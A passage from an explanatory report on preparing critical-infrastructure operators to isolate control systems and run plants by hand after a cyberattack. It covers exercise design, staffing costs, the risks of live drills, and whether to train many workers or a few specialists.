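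The guidance advises companies to test the isolation of all their vital systems, because testing only some may miss a hidden dependency. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and arranging emergency communications. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency gives similar advice, including keeping records by hand and using phone trees, in which each person calls a few others.

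The 2026 document often says that operators "must" do something, but it explains that the word means best practice and that legal duties vary by country. It also says that complete isolation may not be feasible for companies with scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. It advises these companies to strengthen the boundary around their control systems and be able to rebuild them quickly. Isolation also has risks, because the systems miss security updates and staff carrying data across by hand may bring in an infected memory stick.

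### Exercises without engineers

Weiss (2025) complains in *Network tabletop exercises don't include engineering and plant operations* that exercises often leave out the people who would have to run the plant. In a 2015 exercise, malicious software slowed a car assembly line to half speed. The roles covered computing, law, personnel and communications, but not plant operations. In July 2025, Weiss was the only engineer in an exercise about a manufacturer whose production had stopped. The roles were the chief executive, the heads of technology, finance and information security, and a lawyer. All four groups assumed that a perfect backup would restart the factory. The scenario included no such backup, and the groups could not decide what to do.

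Weiss adds that restarting a petrochemical plant safely takes more than a good backup, because the equipment has its own requirements. An engineer in the room might have pointed this out early.

Weiss bases this criticism on two exercises he attended, and he makes his living as a consultant on control systems. The Norwegian scenario does better because it gives roles to control system staff and local operations managers when the trouble begins and when the company tries to limit the damage. But it assigns the recovery stage only to those responsible for systems operation and the computing department. Weiss thinks engineers matter most during the restart, so his criticism partly applies to this scenario too.

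### What practice costs

Employing enough people to run a plant by hand often costs more than taking them away from production to train. Suppose a plant needs two people on duty with its automation and six without it. Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week, so the plant employs about eight people and would need about 25 to run by hand for three months. Giving 25 people two days of practice a year takes 50 working days, less than a quarter of one employee's year. Employing the 17 extra people costs far more, and practice cannot make up for their absence. The 2025 Australian guidance lists staffing levels as one reason companies may struggle with isolation at first.

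A company may instead be able to provide less service. The guidance tells operators to prioritize critical services, and the 2026 document suggests working out how much electricity or water the most important customers need. A plant supplying only a hospital and a military base might manage with four people on duty. Water companies have less freedom to do this because their networks are not built to supply one customer and drop another, as CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out.

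Live practice can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Suppose a drill on working equipment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an accident and lowers the chance of staff failing in a real takeover from 30% to 10%. If the accident and the failed takeover would do equal harm, the drill is worthwhile only if the chance of a real takeover before the skill fades is more than 1 in 400 (0.0005/0.2). If a simulator alone would lower the failure rate to 15%, the live drill lowers it by only another five percentage points, and the threshold rises to 1 in 100.

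Managers can make live drills safer by holding them in mild weather, with extra staff and with the automation ready to resume. But such drills are weak evidence of how well staff would cope on a winter night, when an adversary might prefer to strike. Simulators are better for practicing in hard conditions. Live drills are most useful for discovering what a simulator leaves out, such as a seized valve or a missing key.

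Some equipment has no manual mode, as Hydro discovered, so people can't practise running it by hand. It is better to learn this in a drill than during an attack. The company can put manual controls back, install a simple automatic backup, or train people to rebuild the automation.

### Many people or a few specialists

A company with a fixed training budget can give many employees a little practice or a few employees a lot. Suppose a company has 800 hours of training to give each year. It could train 50 field workers for 16 hours each or ten specialists for 80 hours each. In crews of two, the field workers would form 25 crews and the specialists would form five. An ordinary crew needs 4.5 hours at each site, and a specialist crew needs three.

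| Sites that need a visit | 25 ordinary crews | 5 specialist crews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 50 | 9 hours | 30 hours |

The specialists handle a small incident better than the ordinary crews do, but a large one much worse. They are also at a disadvantage at night, because ten people who each work 40 hours a week can keep only two or three on duty around the clock. The example assumes that a little practice makes the ordinary crews useful. If it didn't, the specialists might be the only people who could do the job.

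The time available to act matters even more than numbers. Drivers, pilots and bedside nurses have to act before any specialist could arrive, so all of them need the practice. A specialist reserve suits work that can wait a few hours and is too complicated to teach everyone, such as rebuilding a controller or checking whether someone has tampered with a relay.

None of the studies described here compared the two approaches directly. The 2015 attack in Ukraine supports broad practice, since crews had to visit more than 50 substations, but to recover, the Polish plant relied on a few people who knew how to reload its controllers. Mengelkoch and colleagues found that pilots had lost much of their procedural skill after four months, which suggests that an annual refresher may be too infrequent for complicated procedures. The driving experiments and Hagl and colleagues' study of controllers tested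 people soon after training or instruction, so they give little help in deciding how often people should practise.

However often operators train, a company can stagger their sessions. If 12 operators each train once a year, all in the same week, none of them will have practised recently eleven months later. If one trains each month instead, three will always have practised within the past three months, and the company can try to put one of those three on each of the main shifts.

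Hiring the specialists from outside is risky. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in a crisis companies will compete for the same suppliers, engineers and incident responders.
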